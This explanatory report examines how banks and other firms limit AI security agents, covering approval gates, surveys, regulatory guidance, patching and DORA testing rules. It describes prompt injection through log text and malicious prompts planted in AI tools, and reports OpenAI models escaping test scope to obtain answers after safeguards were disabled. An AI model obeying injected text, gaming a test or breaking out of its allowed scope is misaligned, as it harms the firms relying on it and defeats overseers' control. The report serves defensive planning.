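Banks and utilities have good reason not to publish what their security agents can do, because attackers would read it. In one of the few public examples from banking, described in the FSB's draft, a large bank's agent proposes fraud rules for staff to approve. For network defence, the most informative account comes from Exeter Finance, an auto lender, and Tyson Foods, a food producer. Neither is a bank or a utility, although the US government classes food and agriculture as a critical infrastructure sector.

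At the 2026 RSAC Conference, a security industry event in San Francisco, Ankit Gupta of Exeter and Shilpi Mittal of Tyson described an AI assistant they had built for their security operations centres. It summarised alerts, gathered evidence from different tools, linked each claim to its source and drafted the first messages about an incident. It also suggested what the analyst should look up next.

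The assistant was useful for this work, but Gupta and Mittal said it created new incidents when the teams asked it to make decisions or act on alerts. They compared it to a junior analyst who drafts well but becomes dangerous when guessing or acting without constraints. American Banker's account doesn't describe the individual incidents, so it is unclear how many came from the model's misjudgements and how many from misleading text in the alerts.

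The engineers treated support tickets, system logs and pasted images as untrusted and considered the text in them a serious threat, because a language model does not reliably separate instructions from data. An attacker who can write to a log can get text into the model's input, and writing to a log may require only a failed login under an odd username.

The teams adopted a rule they called "no gate, no action". The assistant had read-only access by default, and an analyst had to approve any response. The assistant also had to cite specific evidence for every claim. The teams kept scoring its work automatically, ran simulated attacks against it and tracked its versions as they would for any live software.

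With these limits, the average time to detect a threat fell by 36%, the average time to respond fell by 22%, and the false-positive rate fell by 16 percentage points. Gupta attributed the gains to documentation and evidence gathering, not to autonomous response. The two engineers were reporting on their own system and had no comparable team working without it, so other changes may explain part of the improvement.

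These results are a good reason to start with a read-only assistant, but a weaker reason to rule out all autonomous containment. A 22% reduction shortens a one-hour response to about 47 minutes, which is still a long time to leave ransomware running. Gupta and Mittal reported no results for a narrow exception, such as letting the assistant disconnect office laptops, one at a time, if a separate fixed rule also detects ransomware.

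### Who lets AI contain attacks

Three companies that sell AI security tools published surveys in 2026. The surveys show the most hesitation about containment. Their figures seem to conflict mainly because the companies asked different questions.

Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) gives the clearest picture of what firms allow. Darktrace asked more than 1,500 security leaders and practitioners in several countries how much autonomy AI has in their security operations centre. Only 14% chose the highest level, at which AI can act independently, "including taking some remediation actions" (dealing with an attack or its effects). Another 70% said AI could act with human approval, 13% said it could only recommend, and 2% said it played no role in decisions.

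Respondents gave a single answer for the whole centre, although permissions can differ between systems. A bank whose agent disconnects laptops by itself but needs approval for servers could reasonably choose either of the top two levels. Among chief information security officers, 18% chose the highest level, compared with 9% of threat analysts. Darktrace suspects that the executives overestimate how advanced their organisations are. This is plausible, because analysts work with the tools every day, but the two groups may also come from different kinds of firm.

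Torq, which sells security automation software, hired the research company Sapio to survey more than 450 security leaders in four countries to find out whether AI had simplified or complicated security operations (*The 2026 AI SOC Leadership Report*, 2026). Torq's *2026 AI SOC Leadership Report Highlights* (2026) reports that 92% of leaders were confident in AI for containment and 95% for remediation, but 37% were using it for each.

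Torq concludes that teams believe AI can do the work but aren't letting it. However, the gap was just as wide for sorting alerts, where 97% were confident in AI and 35% were using it. A wrongly sorted alert doesn't take a server offline, so fear of disrupting the business can't be the whole explanation. Some firms may not have bought or connected the tools yet. A team can also be confident in AI but unwilling to let it act without approval.

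Only 3% of Torq's respondents wanted a person to approve everything, and 72% were comfortable with autonomous AI for alerts of medium severity or lower. Torq asked what leaders would accept, while Darktrace asked what they had, so these results are compatible with Darktrace's 70%. But an alert's severity is a poor guide to how much autonomy to allow, because a medium-severity alert on a payment server can lead an agent to take a far more damaging action than a critical alert on a laptop.

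In Strike48's survey of 100 people, 84% agreed that agents should do the first level of security work, which is mostly sorting alerts and making initial checks, but only 22% were ready to automate it fully. With so few respondents, the 22% could be off by about eight points either way, even if Strike48 had chosen them at random. The gap is too large to be chance, but it may exaggerate the distrust, since a leader can want agents to do most of the work while people check it. Still, 52% did not trust agents' output enough to let them act autonomously, and 71% worried that an agent might do something unintended or harmful.

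All three companies benefit if security leaders think that their peers believe in AI and that they themselves are falling behind. Darktrace's 14% is probably the most reliable of the headline figures, because Darktrace sells autonomous response and has little reason to understate how common it is.

The SANS survey is more independent, although its sponsor, Backslash, is a security company, and Bromiley works for Prophet Security, which sells AI for investigating alerts. Among respondents who used AI, 7% described their deployment as fully autonomous, with very little oversight. When SANS asked which AI decisions they were confident in without human interaction, 49% chose threat classification, 37% incident response and 30% confirming that a threat was real.

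That 37% is far below the 92% who told Torq they were confident in AI for containment. The SANS question specified that no human would be involved, which probably explains much of the difference. SANS also asked people to tick every area that applied, and people tend to tick fewer items on a list than they would approve if asked about each one separately. Both figures may be accurate, but the SANS figure is more relevant to a bank deciding whether to remove an approval gate.

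None of this shows how banks differ from other firms. About 9% of the SANS respondents, or roughly 48 people, worked in banking and finance, which is too few for a reliable separate estimate. Regulated firms are probably more cautious than average because they have to consider legal duties and losses to people outside the firm.

Automatic containment is not new, despite the low figures. Microsoft's Defender products can disconnect a device or disable an account when they detect an attack in progress with high confidence, and customers can exempt machines and users. Many firms therefore already accept automatic action from a familiar product within narrow limits. An agent that chooses among many tools is harder to accept because the buyer can't list in advance everything it might do.

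### The Australian advice on cyber defence

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), an intelligence agency, published guidance on 27 May about using AI for defence. It recommends that organisations limit autonomous actions to those that are "narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible", and that people approve high-impact actions.

The bank can apply this test to each containment action. Disconnecting one branch laptop passes if the bank has approved the action in advance. Disabling the overnight payment software's account is just as narrow, but it fails because salaries would be paid late, and enabling the account again wouldn't undo that.

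The guidance would let AI carry out several prepared response plans at once during a surge of attacks, while people oversee the most important decisions. In uncertain cases, the AI should propose containment steps and let human responders decide. After an attack, it may start automatic recovery, but a person should approve anything destructive or irreversible, such as restoring a system from an old copy, because the wrong copy could erase a day of customers' transactions.

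On 24 July, three days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) issued further advice that still encouraged organisations to adopt AI for security. It said agents could become a "powerful force multiplier" for defenders. It recommended starting with clearly defined, lower-risk uses and widening an agent's autonomy, privileges and scope only as confidence grows. It also advised organisations to isolate agents, monitor them continuously, test them with simulated attacks, and be able to interrupt them and reverse their actions.

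The July advice is easier for a bank to follow than the Five Eyes guidance to use agents only for low-risk tasks. If low-risk work is a starting point, the bank can let its agent sort alerts this year and disconnect laptops next year without ignoring official advice. But the agency left the stricter guidance in place and referred readers to it. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate again advised individuals to restrict agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

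### Patching

Patching involves finding a flaw, deciding how urgent it is, writing or obtaining a fix, and installing it. The first three steps can take place away from live systems. An agent that installs the fix needs permission to change the payment server's software and perhaps restart it, so it can stop payments, just as an agent that isolates the server can.

Australia's May guidance suggests using AI to rank patches by how severe each flaw is, whether attackers have a working method to exploit it, and how much an attack would disrupt the organisation. In one example, an AI tool reviews every change a programmer submits and flags new code that stores users' input without checking it properly. The programmer corrects the code before release, so a false alarm takes a few minutes to deal with and doesn't affect customers.

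Supervisors want banks to install patches faster. On 7 July the European Central Bank (ECB) wrote to the chief executives of the largest banks in the euro area, which it supervises, and asked each bank for an action plan by 31 October that included faster patching at scale and better AI-enabled defences (Buch, 2026, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*). A British industry group gave similar guidance in June. It expects that firms may have to fix flaws in days instead of weeks (A&O Shearman, 2026, *CMORG guidance on frontier AI and cyber resilience*).

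Neither call for speed permits an agent to patch by itself. Buch supports AI-based tools for finding flaws if the bank first assesses their benefits and risks and keeps human oversight. *Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, from Canada's banking supervisor, OSFI, warns that frequent patches and updates can increase the risk of outages, such as the one CrowdStrike caused.

Whether to test a patch before installing it depends on how likely an attack is in the meantime. Suppose an attack through a flaw in a bank's payment server would cost $2 million, and the chance of one is 0.5% a day. Leaving the flaw open for a day then costs $10,000 on average. If an untested patch has a 2% chance of stopping the server, which would cost $5 million, installing it at once costs $100,000 on average. If a day of testing would catch four in five faulty patches, it saves $80,000, so the bank should test first.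 If attackers are already using the flaw widely and the daily chance rises to 10%, waiting a day costs $200,000, so the bank should install the patch immediately. The cost of waiting equals the saving from testing when the daily chance is 4%.

A bank could let an agent apply this rule to laptops, where a bad patch does little harm and will show up in the small group that gets it first. For the payment server, it makes more sense for the agent to prepare the patch, test it on a copy and present the results to the person who approves changes. Meanwhile, the agent can propose a temporary defence, such as switching off the vulnerable function.

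AI security tools may find flaws faster than people can check and fix them. The Australian Signals Directorate cautions that defenders benefit from these tools only if they can verify the findings and act on them. It also warns that a tool that can find and patch flaws can exploit them. A bank that runs such a tool should guard its list of unpatched flaws at least as carefully as its passwords.

### Testing defences by simulated attack

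The safest way to test defences with AI is to have it plan an attack without carrying it out. The Australian guidance describes a fictional team that gives a model the organisation's network design, user accounts and known flaws. The model finds that an intruder could combine a harmless-looking setting, an excessive permission and a small software flaw to reach important systems. Fixing any one of the three would block this attack, so the team can choose the easiest.

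A plan may fail in practice, so firms also test it with real attacks on their own systems. An autonomous attack tool needs a route into the network, and it may find passwords and use them to get further in. It can crash a server while probing it, change data or continue into a supplier's systems. Old industrial controllers are especially fragile and can stop working when scanned in a way that an office computer handles easily.

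In the SANS survey, 61% of respondents used AI in simulated attacks, up from 33% in 2025. The most common challenge, cited by 52%, was keeping automated attacks from doing real damage in production. Bromiley points out that an automated tester, unlike a human one, won't hesitate before a destructive action unless it has been instructed to.

These tools can find flaws. CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* describes XBOW, an autonomous attack tool that topped a US ranking of people and companies that report software flaws through the HackerOne platform. In the first half of 2025, it submitted nearly 1,060 reports, and the software's owners confirmed and fixed 130 of the flaws. The other reports may include real flaws that owners were still reviewing or already knew about. But if each report takes 20 minutes to check, 1,060 reports take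 about 350 hours, so a bank that buys such a tool also needs people to deal with its findings.

### Could an autonomous tool test a European bank?

The EU's DORA requires the most important financial firms to undergo threat-led penetration testing, a staged attack on live systems based on the methods of criminals or spies who might target the firm. Large banks have to do it at least every three years, according to the European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025). The binding detailed rules are in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025).

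A small control team inside the bank manages the test. An outside company studies who might attack the bank and how, and the testers turn at least three of its scenarios into attacks. The active phase lasts at least 12 weeks. The bank's defenders don't know about the test, because knowing would make them more alert than usual. The authority's test managers follow every stage.

The regulation's requirements for external testers are written for people. A team must have a manager with at least five years' experience in this kind of testing and at least two more testers with two years each. Between them, they must have worked on at least five earlier assignments. The testing company must provide CVs, copies of certificates, five references and insurance that covers misconduct and negligence. The team also needs skills in deceiving employees and entering buildings, which a software tool can only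 partly cover.

Article 27 of DORA, reproduced in Advisera's *DORA Chapter 4 Article 27*, also requires testers to be of the "highest suitability and reputability" and to hold accredited certification or follow a formal code of conduct. Some firms may use their own employees as testers but must hire outsiders for every third test. FMA's *DORA*, a page from Austria's financial regulator, explains that significant banks under ECB supervision may use only external testers.

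An autonomous tool therefore can't be the testing team. The regulation lets a bank hire testers who lack some of the required qualifications, but only in exceptional circumstances and with measures to offset the risk. This exception is for banks that cannot find qualified testers, so a bank that merely preferred software would struggle to qualify. The authority can also block the contract.

A qualified team could still use an autonomous tool, because the requirements cover who the testers are and what they do, not which software they use. It is less clear whether the team could keep the tool within the rules. Testers may not destroy equipment without authorisation, make uncontrolled changes to data or systems, deliberately interrupt critical functions, or attack systems outside the agreed scope. They must have kill switches linked to the test's scope and dates, and remove any malicious software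 they installed. The exception for unqualified testers doesn't relax any of these duties.

OpenAI's models broke the equivalent of the scope rule in July. The Australian Signals Directorate says they were trying to get the answers to a test of hacking ability, and got out partly through a previously unknown flaw in software on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI had deliberately switched off safeguards that normally restrict such activity. The maker of an attack tool may have to loosen some of the same safeguards, because they could block the attacks the tool is meant to carry out.

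The testers should therefore enforce the scope outside the tool, with a gateway that lets it connect only to approved machines. This makes the test somewhat less realistic, because a real intruder discovers new machines along the way. Under the regulation, the head of the control team and the test managers must approve any change of target, so a tool that finds a route into an unlisted system would stop and wait for their decision. With at least 12 weeks available, there is time for this delay, and the testers can report the tool's progress at the required weekly meetings.

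An AI agent on the defending side can also disrupt the bank during a test. The regulation requires the control team to plan for damage that the defenders might do, including interrupting critical activities. The bank's security agent should treat the staged attack as real, but it may then isolate the payment server and stop real payments. The control team must contain such an escalation, yet the agent can act before anyone on the team has read the alert. Telling the agent about the test would spoil the result. It is better to keep the usual approval gate on the payment server and ensure that someone on the control team can quickly reverse the isolation.

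Banks can use autonomous attack tools more freely in their ordinary tests. DORA requires yearly tests of the systems that support critical functions, and the experience requirements for threat-led testers don't apply to these yearly tests. An annex to the ECB's letter to banks recommends exercises with high-speed, high-volume attacks, so XBOW, which has an obvious commercial interest, exaggerates when it complains that the letter tells banks to speed up their defences but doesn't mention testing them at the same speed. But the company is right that a test every three years, or even every quarter, reveals little about a network that changes every week. A bank could run an autonomous tool nightly against a copy of its network and weekly against a few live laptops, and have human testers supervise any attack on the payment server.

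## How the limits affect adoption and what delay costs

Surveys of financial firms show that most already use AI agents, though usually under supervision, despite a common complaint that permissions, narrow scope and long testing together keep regulated firms from using them. The limits more clearly affect what firms buy and how long they test it, and some of that delay is harmful when an intruder needs only minutes.

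### Agents are common, but few act alone

In a Cloud Security Alliance survey of the financial sector, 62% of respondents said their organisation used AI agents (*Is Financial Services Ready for Agentic Payments?*, 2026). The alliance, a non-profit that promotes cloud security, received 340 responses in early 2026, according to the software supplier Cognetryx. The survey's sponsor, Anjuna, sells software for governing AI, so it benefits if firms worry about their agents.

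*The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) gives a slightly lower figure. Of the financial firms it surveyed, 52% were adopting agents, including 29% that were still in a pilot and only 23% that had moved beyond one.

In the Cloud Security Alliance survey, 55% of organisations with agents kept a person actively overseeing the work, 33% let agents act alone in low-risk cases, and 5% let them take critical actions alone. Banking Dive adds these figures up and reports that 93% of the firms give their agents autonomy, but that total includes the 55% that keep a person watching. Among all organisations surveyed, including those without agents, about 24% let an agent act alone in at least some cases, and about 3% let it do so for critical actions.

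The best-known evidence that caution has slowed adoption comes from a single unnamed source, who said in the November story carried by Hindustan Times that the break-in at Hugging Face had a chilling effect on banks' adoption of the latest AI models. The same story reports that all the major US banks use agents, in work such as payments and wealth management. The source also described the tighter limits as a response to the break-in. If that is right, the limits may have helped banks keep using agents that they would otherwise have switched off.

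### Regulation is hard to separate from other obstacles

When the Cambridge researchers asked financial firms what made AI adoption difficult, 41% chose a shortage of talent and 40% chose data. Money, infrastructure and the difficulty of measuring results also ranked above the regulatory and legal environment, which 23% chose. PYMNTS reports that 30% of financial firms in its research named poor or fragmented data as their largest obstacle.

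The 23% probably understates the effect of rules, because rules can also cause the other problems. In the Cambridge survey, 41% of AI suppliers said their financial clients faced restrictions on sharing data, including privacy laws and laws that keep data in one country. A bank whose lawyers won't let customer records leave the country might tick "data" on the form, and one that can't find anyone qualified to validate an agent might tick "talent".

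Some firms may blame regulation when they drop projects they couldn't afford or didn't trust. Many would also limit their agents without being required to, since a bank loses money if an agent halts its payments. Surveys can't easily isolate the effect of regulation because managers can only guess what their firms would have done without it.

Comparisons between groups of firms give weak evidence that rules slow adoption. In the Cambridge survey, 57% of fintechs (newer, technology-based financial firms) were adopting agents, compared with 45% of traditional institutions. If both groups were random samples, chance would produce a gap this large only about once in 40 tries. Fintechs often face lighter regulation, which may explain the gap, but they also have fewer old systems, and fewer of them complained about their data (34%, compared with 49%). Lighter regulation or fewer problems with systems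 and data could also explain why firms in emerging and developing economies reported more advanced use of AI than those in rich countries.

Comparisons with other industries don't show finance falling behind. In mid-2025 the consulting firm McKinsey surveyed companies in all industries and found that 23% were scaling up an agent somewhere in the business and another 39% were experimenting. Cambridge also found 23% for finance, but its report came out about nine months later, when adoption in other industries had probably risen, and the two surveys defined adoption differently.

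The EU's AI Act may provide a better test of whether rules slow adoption. From December 2027, its high-risk duties will apply to AI that prices life and health insurance, but not to AI that prices car insurance. Some insurers sell all three, with the same budget and many of the same staff. If those insurers then adopt agents more slowly for life and health pricing than for car pricing, the rules will be a likely cause.

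Cloud computing is an encouraging precedent. Banks had many of the same worries about it, yet 98% of financial organisations in a Cloud Security Alliance survey used some form of it by 2023, up from 91% in 2020. Security Magazine's *57% of financial organizations use multiple cloud service providers* (2023) reports that the pace of adoption depended on how quickly suppliers and financial firms could meet security expectations and show that they followed the rules. However, a bank could count as using "some form" of cloud computing while still running its payment system on its own premises.

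### What firms buy under these limits

Limits affect what suppliers build as well as when customers buy. A supplier selling a security agent to a bank needs to offer a read-only mode and an approval mode, because few security teams let AI act alone. It may also need a version that runs on the bank's own computers. In the Cambridge survey, 39% of traditional institutions relied on their own or local computing facilities, compared with 23% of fintechs.

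Running the agent in-house keeps sensitive logs inside the bank and stops the supplier from changing the model overnight, but the bank then has to buy the hardware and install updates itself. It may also have to use a weaker model, because some leading developers offer their best models only through the cloud. A weaker model puts a security agent at a disadvantage, since attackers can use whichever model they like.

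Hindustan Times reports that banks also need to log which systems an agent accessed, what it did and whether a person approved it. If an agent comes without these logs, the bank has to build them itself, as the US lender did when it had to change and retest every tool.

Contracts are harder to settle because regulators disagree with financial firms and AI suppliers about who should be responsible for mistakes. In the Cambridge survey, 38% of regulators said responsibility for harm should rest mainly with the regulated firm, but only 18% of firms and 16% of suppliers agreed. Firms and suppliers most often wanted to decide case by case. Firms (22%) and suppliers (24%) were also more likely than regulators (9%) to favor shared liability. A bank therefore can't expect its supervisor to excuse it because the supplier caused the harm, and has a reason to negotiate compensation from the supplier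 before signing a contract.

Contracts need a separate clause on model changes. The FSB warns that suppliers may replace the model inside a product without adequate notice. For services that support critical functions, DORA already requires contracts to make the supplier report developments that could seriously affect its ability to meet agreed service levels. But a new model might meet every target for speed and availability and still isolate different machines. A right to delay changes is therefore of little use unless the contract also requires notice of any new model.

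### Longer pilots and smaller banks

Banks rarely publish how long they take to approve an AI tool, so nobody can say how many months the limits add. A bank can still work out when a longer pilot is worth the wait.

Suppose a bank suffers four ransomware attacks a year that a security agent could contain early, saving $50,000 each time. Six more months of testing would cost the bank $100,000 in avoidable damage. The extra testing might uncover a fault that would disconnect all 4,000 of the bank's laptops, at a cost of $2 million or more. The delay saves money on average if the testing has more than a 5% chance of finding such a fault.

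If a reliable cap stopped the agent after 80 laptops, the same fault would cost $40,000. Six months of extra testing would then cost more than the fault, even if the fault were certain to be there. A tight scope can therefore speed up adoption, because the bank needs less evidence before it lets the agent start.

Small institutions take longer to collect that evidence. If an agent makes 20 disconnections a day across a large bank's 4,000 laptops, the bank collects 300 cases in 15 days. At the same rate, a bank with 80 laptops would see one disconnection every two and a half days and need about two years to collect 300 cases, by which time the supplier would have replaced the model several times.

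Testing also costs a small bank more in proportion to its size. At $60 an hour, the 200 hours of analyst time needed to check 3,000 trials cost $12,000, which is $3 per laptop at the large bank and $150 at the small one. AI budgets are often modest, with 53% of financial firms in the Cambridge survey spending less than $100,000 a year. Of the organisations that spent more, 62% had reached an advanced stage of adoption, compared with 40% of all the financial firms, though advanced adoption also leads firms to spend more.

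The FSB would let smaller and simpler institutions adapt its practices or apply only the relevant ones. This flexibility is reasonable when an agent can only disrupt the small bank using it, but it does less to help the bank find out whether the agent works. A small bank could get better evidence by asking the supplier for results from similar customers, ideally checked by someone the supplier doesn't choose, and then running a short test that covers anything unusual about its own network.

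### How fast intruders move

The case against delay is strongest during an attack. Security companies measure breakout time, the time between an intruder's first access and their first move to another machine. CrowdStrike (2026) reports that criminals took an average of 29 minutes in 2025, down from 48 minutes a year earlier, and that the fastest took 27 seconds. *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (Salivio, 2026) describes an intrusion in which data theft began within four minutes.

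CrowdStrike sells software that responds to attacks, so it benefits when customers feel rushed, and its figures cover only the intrusions it observed. But a few slow criminals can raise an average considerably, so more than half of the criminals may have taken less than the 29-minute average.

Suppose an intruder takes over the laptop in the mortgage department at two in the morning. The monitoring software raises an alert after one minute, and the agent investigates for two more minutes. The table compares an agent that may disconnect the laptop at once with one that must wait 30 minutes for an analyst.

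| Time | Intruder | Agent acts at once | Agent waits for approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:00 | Takes over the laptop | No alert yet | No alert yet |
| 2:01 | Looks around | Starts investigating | Starts investigating |
| 2:03 | Still on one laptop | Disconnects the laptop | Asks the analyst |
| 2:04 | Starts copying data, if as fast as the four-minute case | The laptop is offline | The theft begins |
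| 2:29 | Moves to a second machine, if average | The laptop is offline | The intruder spreads |
| 2:33 | May be on several machines | The analyst reviews the case | The laptop goes offline |

If the agent must wait for approval, the average intruder escapes four minutes before the agent disconnects the laptop. The faster intruder copies data for 29 minutes, or about 22 gigabytes at 100 megabits a second. An intruder as fast as the fastest one CrowdStrike recorded would reach a second machine before the first alert, so neither agent would stop the spread by disconnecting one laptop.

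A quicker analyst would remove much of the difference. If approval took two minutes, the laptop would be offline at 2:05 and the thief would have had one minute. But keeping an analyst available around the clock costs about $526,000 a year at $60 an hour, and a tired analyst may approve requests without checking them.

The timeline also depends on the early alert. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, found that intruders in the cases it investigated in 2024 had gone unnoticed for a median of 11 days. After a delay that long, waiting another half hour for approval hardly matters. A bank that detects attacks late should spend on better monitoring before it tries to speed up approvals.

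Containing the laptop early also means that people less often face the hardest decision, whether to stop the bank's payments. If the agent takes the laptop offline at 2:03, the average intruder never gets near the payment server. If the analyst suspects that the intruder has already moved beyond the laptop, the analyst has more time to check.

Adopting agents in a hurry creates its own risks. CrowdStrike reports that attackers planted malicious prompts in AI tools at more than 90 organisations. In its *2026 Threat Hunting Report*, CrowdStrike (2026) adds that AI agents' activity now generates 2.5 times as many leads for its investigators as human activity, which makes real attacks harder to spot.

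### More flaws, and faster attacks on them

Attackers are also quick to use newly published flaws. CrowdStrike looked at attacks from January to June 2026 on flaws for which working attack code had been released, and 88% of those it observed came within 48 hours of the release. In one case, a state-linked group began attacking about 20 hours after a Linux flaw became public.

Not all of this activity is equally dangerous. About 94% of the events CrowdStrike recorded in the first day after that Linux disclosure were related to people testing the published code. The 88% figure also doesn't measure how many flaws attackers use, because it leaves out flaws that nobody attacked.

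Defenders also have a great many flaws to deal with. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 93,450 published between January and 9 November, which puts the year on course for about 109,000. VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, credits Anthropic with only about 0.5% of them, but other developers' AI tools find flaws too. Hindustan Times reports that AI is greatly speeding up the discovery of flaws, and that fixing them quickly is already a challenge for banks.

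A growing number of these flaws is a reason to worry even if attackers exploit only a small share of them. If attackers exploited 1% every year, a rise from 50,000 flaws to 100,000 would increase the number exploited from 500 to 1,000.

### Finding flaws is easier than fixing them

If approval rules were the main obstacle to better defence, AI tools that are free to search for flaws should quickly make software safer. Project Glasswing offers a partial test. Anthropic launched it in April 2026 to give selected organisations access to its Mythos model for finding flaws. The company also scans open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, and publishes the results. The table shows Anthropic's (2026) figures for 2 November.

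| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Anthropic's models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers, including some without outside review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

For the last row, VulnCheck counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, compared with Anthropic's 629. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) compares the 217 with 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. According to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), the 629 also include fixes from maintainers who never replied to the report. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) counts a flaw as patched if a fix arrived after the report, so the maintainer may have learned of the flaw from somebody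 else. The patched share is about 4% on VulnCheck's count and 12% on Anthropic's.

The backlog is partly due to timing. The ledger grew from 2,736 entries in early September to 7,349 in early November, which means many maintainers had had only weeks to respond. Anthropic describes patches as a lagging indicator.

VulnCheck also points out that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that the danger was overstated. The low number may partly reflect successful defense, because when defenders find a flaw first, maintainers can often fix it before attackers learn of it.

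A shortage of people accounts for much of the rest. Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step" and has confirmed flaws that it hasn't had the capacity to report. The review works like an approval gate because a person checks the AI's finding before anyone outside sees it. By early October, Anthropic had skipped this check for nearly 5,000 reports, which it sent to maintainers who had asked for everything.

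Maintainers then assessed the reports. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had assessed 25 of 34 published reports from Anthropic by early November. He confirmed six vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and rejected the other 19 reports because they didn't describe vulnerabilities. By contrast, the outside firms had confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed. Curl is only one project, and its code is unusually well checked, so other maintainers may get more useful reports.

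KIberblick runs a much smaller AI search for flaws, in which people check every finding before reporting it. It says it has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects and that maintainers have fixed 80% of them. The contrast suggests that careful checking gets a larger share of reported flaws fixed, although the site is praising its own work and 120 flaws are much easier to handle than 5,000.

Companies with paid engineers can respond faster. In May, Anthropic said that the latest release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company taking part in Glasswing, contained over five times as many patches as usual. Such fixes create more work for a bank, which has to test and install them.

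### Whether permission or capacity is the bottleneck

Suppose 1% of the roughly 100,000 new flaws a year affect software that a bank uses. The bank would have to install 1,000 patches a year, or about 20 a week. If each patch takes six hours to test and install, that is 120 hours of work a week, enough for three full-time employees. Approving each patch takes another ten minutes, or a little over three hours a week in total. Letting an agent install patches without approval would therefore cut the work by less than 3%.

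An agent that did the testing could save far more time, and it could work on a copy of the system without permission to touch the live one. The bank can also reduce the urgent work, because if attackers use 1% of the 1,000 flaws, only about ten matter that year. The bank can't know in advance which ones, but the release of working attack code is a useful warning. CrowdStrike's figures suggest that the bank should then aim to patch within a day or two.

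Disconnecting a laptop to contain an attack takes seconds, but in the timeline, 30 of the 33 minutes before the laptop went offline were spent waiting for approval. A bank that wants faster defence would therefore gain much more by relaxing approval for laptop disconnections than for patches.

### Approving reversible actions in advance

The FSB's warning about the risks of not adopting AI extends to cyber defence. In its June draft, the FSB says that AI can analyse large amounts of data in real time and spot attacks faster than human analysts, with fewer false alarms, which helps firms to contain them. The warning is plausible, but it supports using AI for detection more directly than letting AI act alone. A read-only agent that raised the alarm promptly would already be a large improvement on having no agent.

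A bank can also remove the 30-minute wait without giving up human approval. Firms have long classed some routine technical work as a "standard change", which a manager approves once and staff can then repeat without asking. A bank could approve an agent's routine actions in the same way. The risk-based approval triggers that CNA reported in the FSB's final guidance would allow this. The 33% of organisations that let their agents act alone in low-risk cases already do roughly this.

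For the mortgage laptop, the advance approval might cover disconnecting one office laptop at a time, up to the usual cap, when both the agent and a separate fixed rule detect ransomware. It would name the analyst who reviews each case in the morning and the technician who can reconnect the machine at night, and it would expire after three months unless somebody renewed it.

Deciding what counts as reversible is the hard part. A technician can reconnect any laptop in minutes, but if a trader needs that laptop to close a large position before the market shuts, the loss is permanent. The bank should therefore judge an action by how quickly work can resume and what the interruption costs meanwhile, and leave a few laptops off the pre-approved list. If reconnecting a laptop takes two days because the help desk is busy, the bank shouldn't approve its disconnection in advance as though reconnecting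 it took ten minutes.

Advance approval doesn't help with isolating the payment server, which still needs a person's decision. Even if the agent is allowed to block new internet connections in the meantime, an intruder who reaches the server within minutes may do serious damage before anyone answers. The bank therefore also has to pay for someone to be on call.
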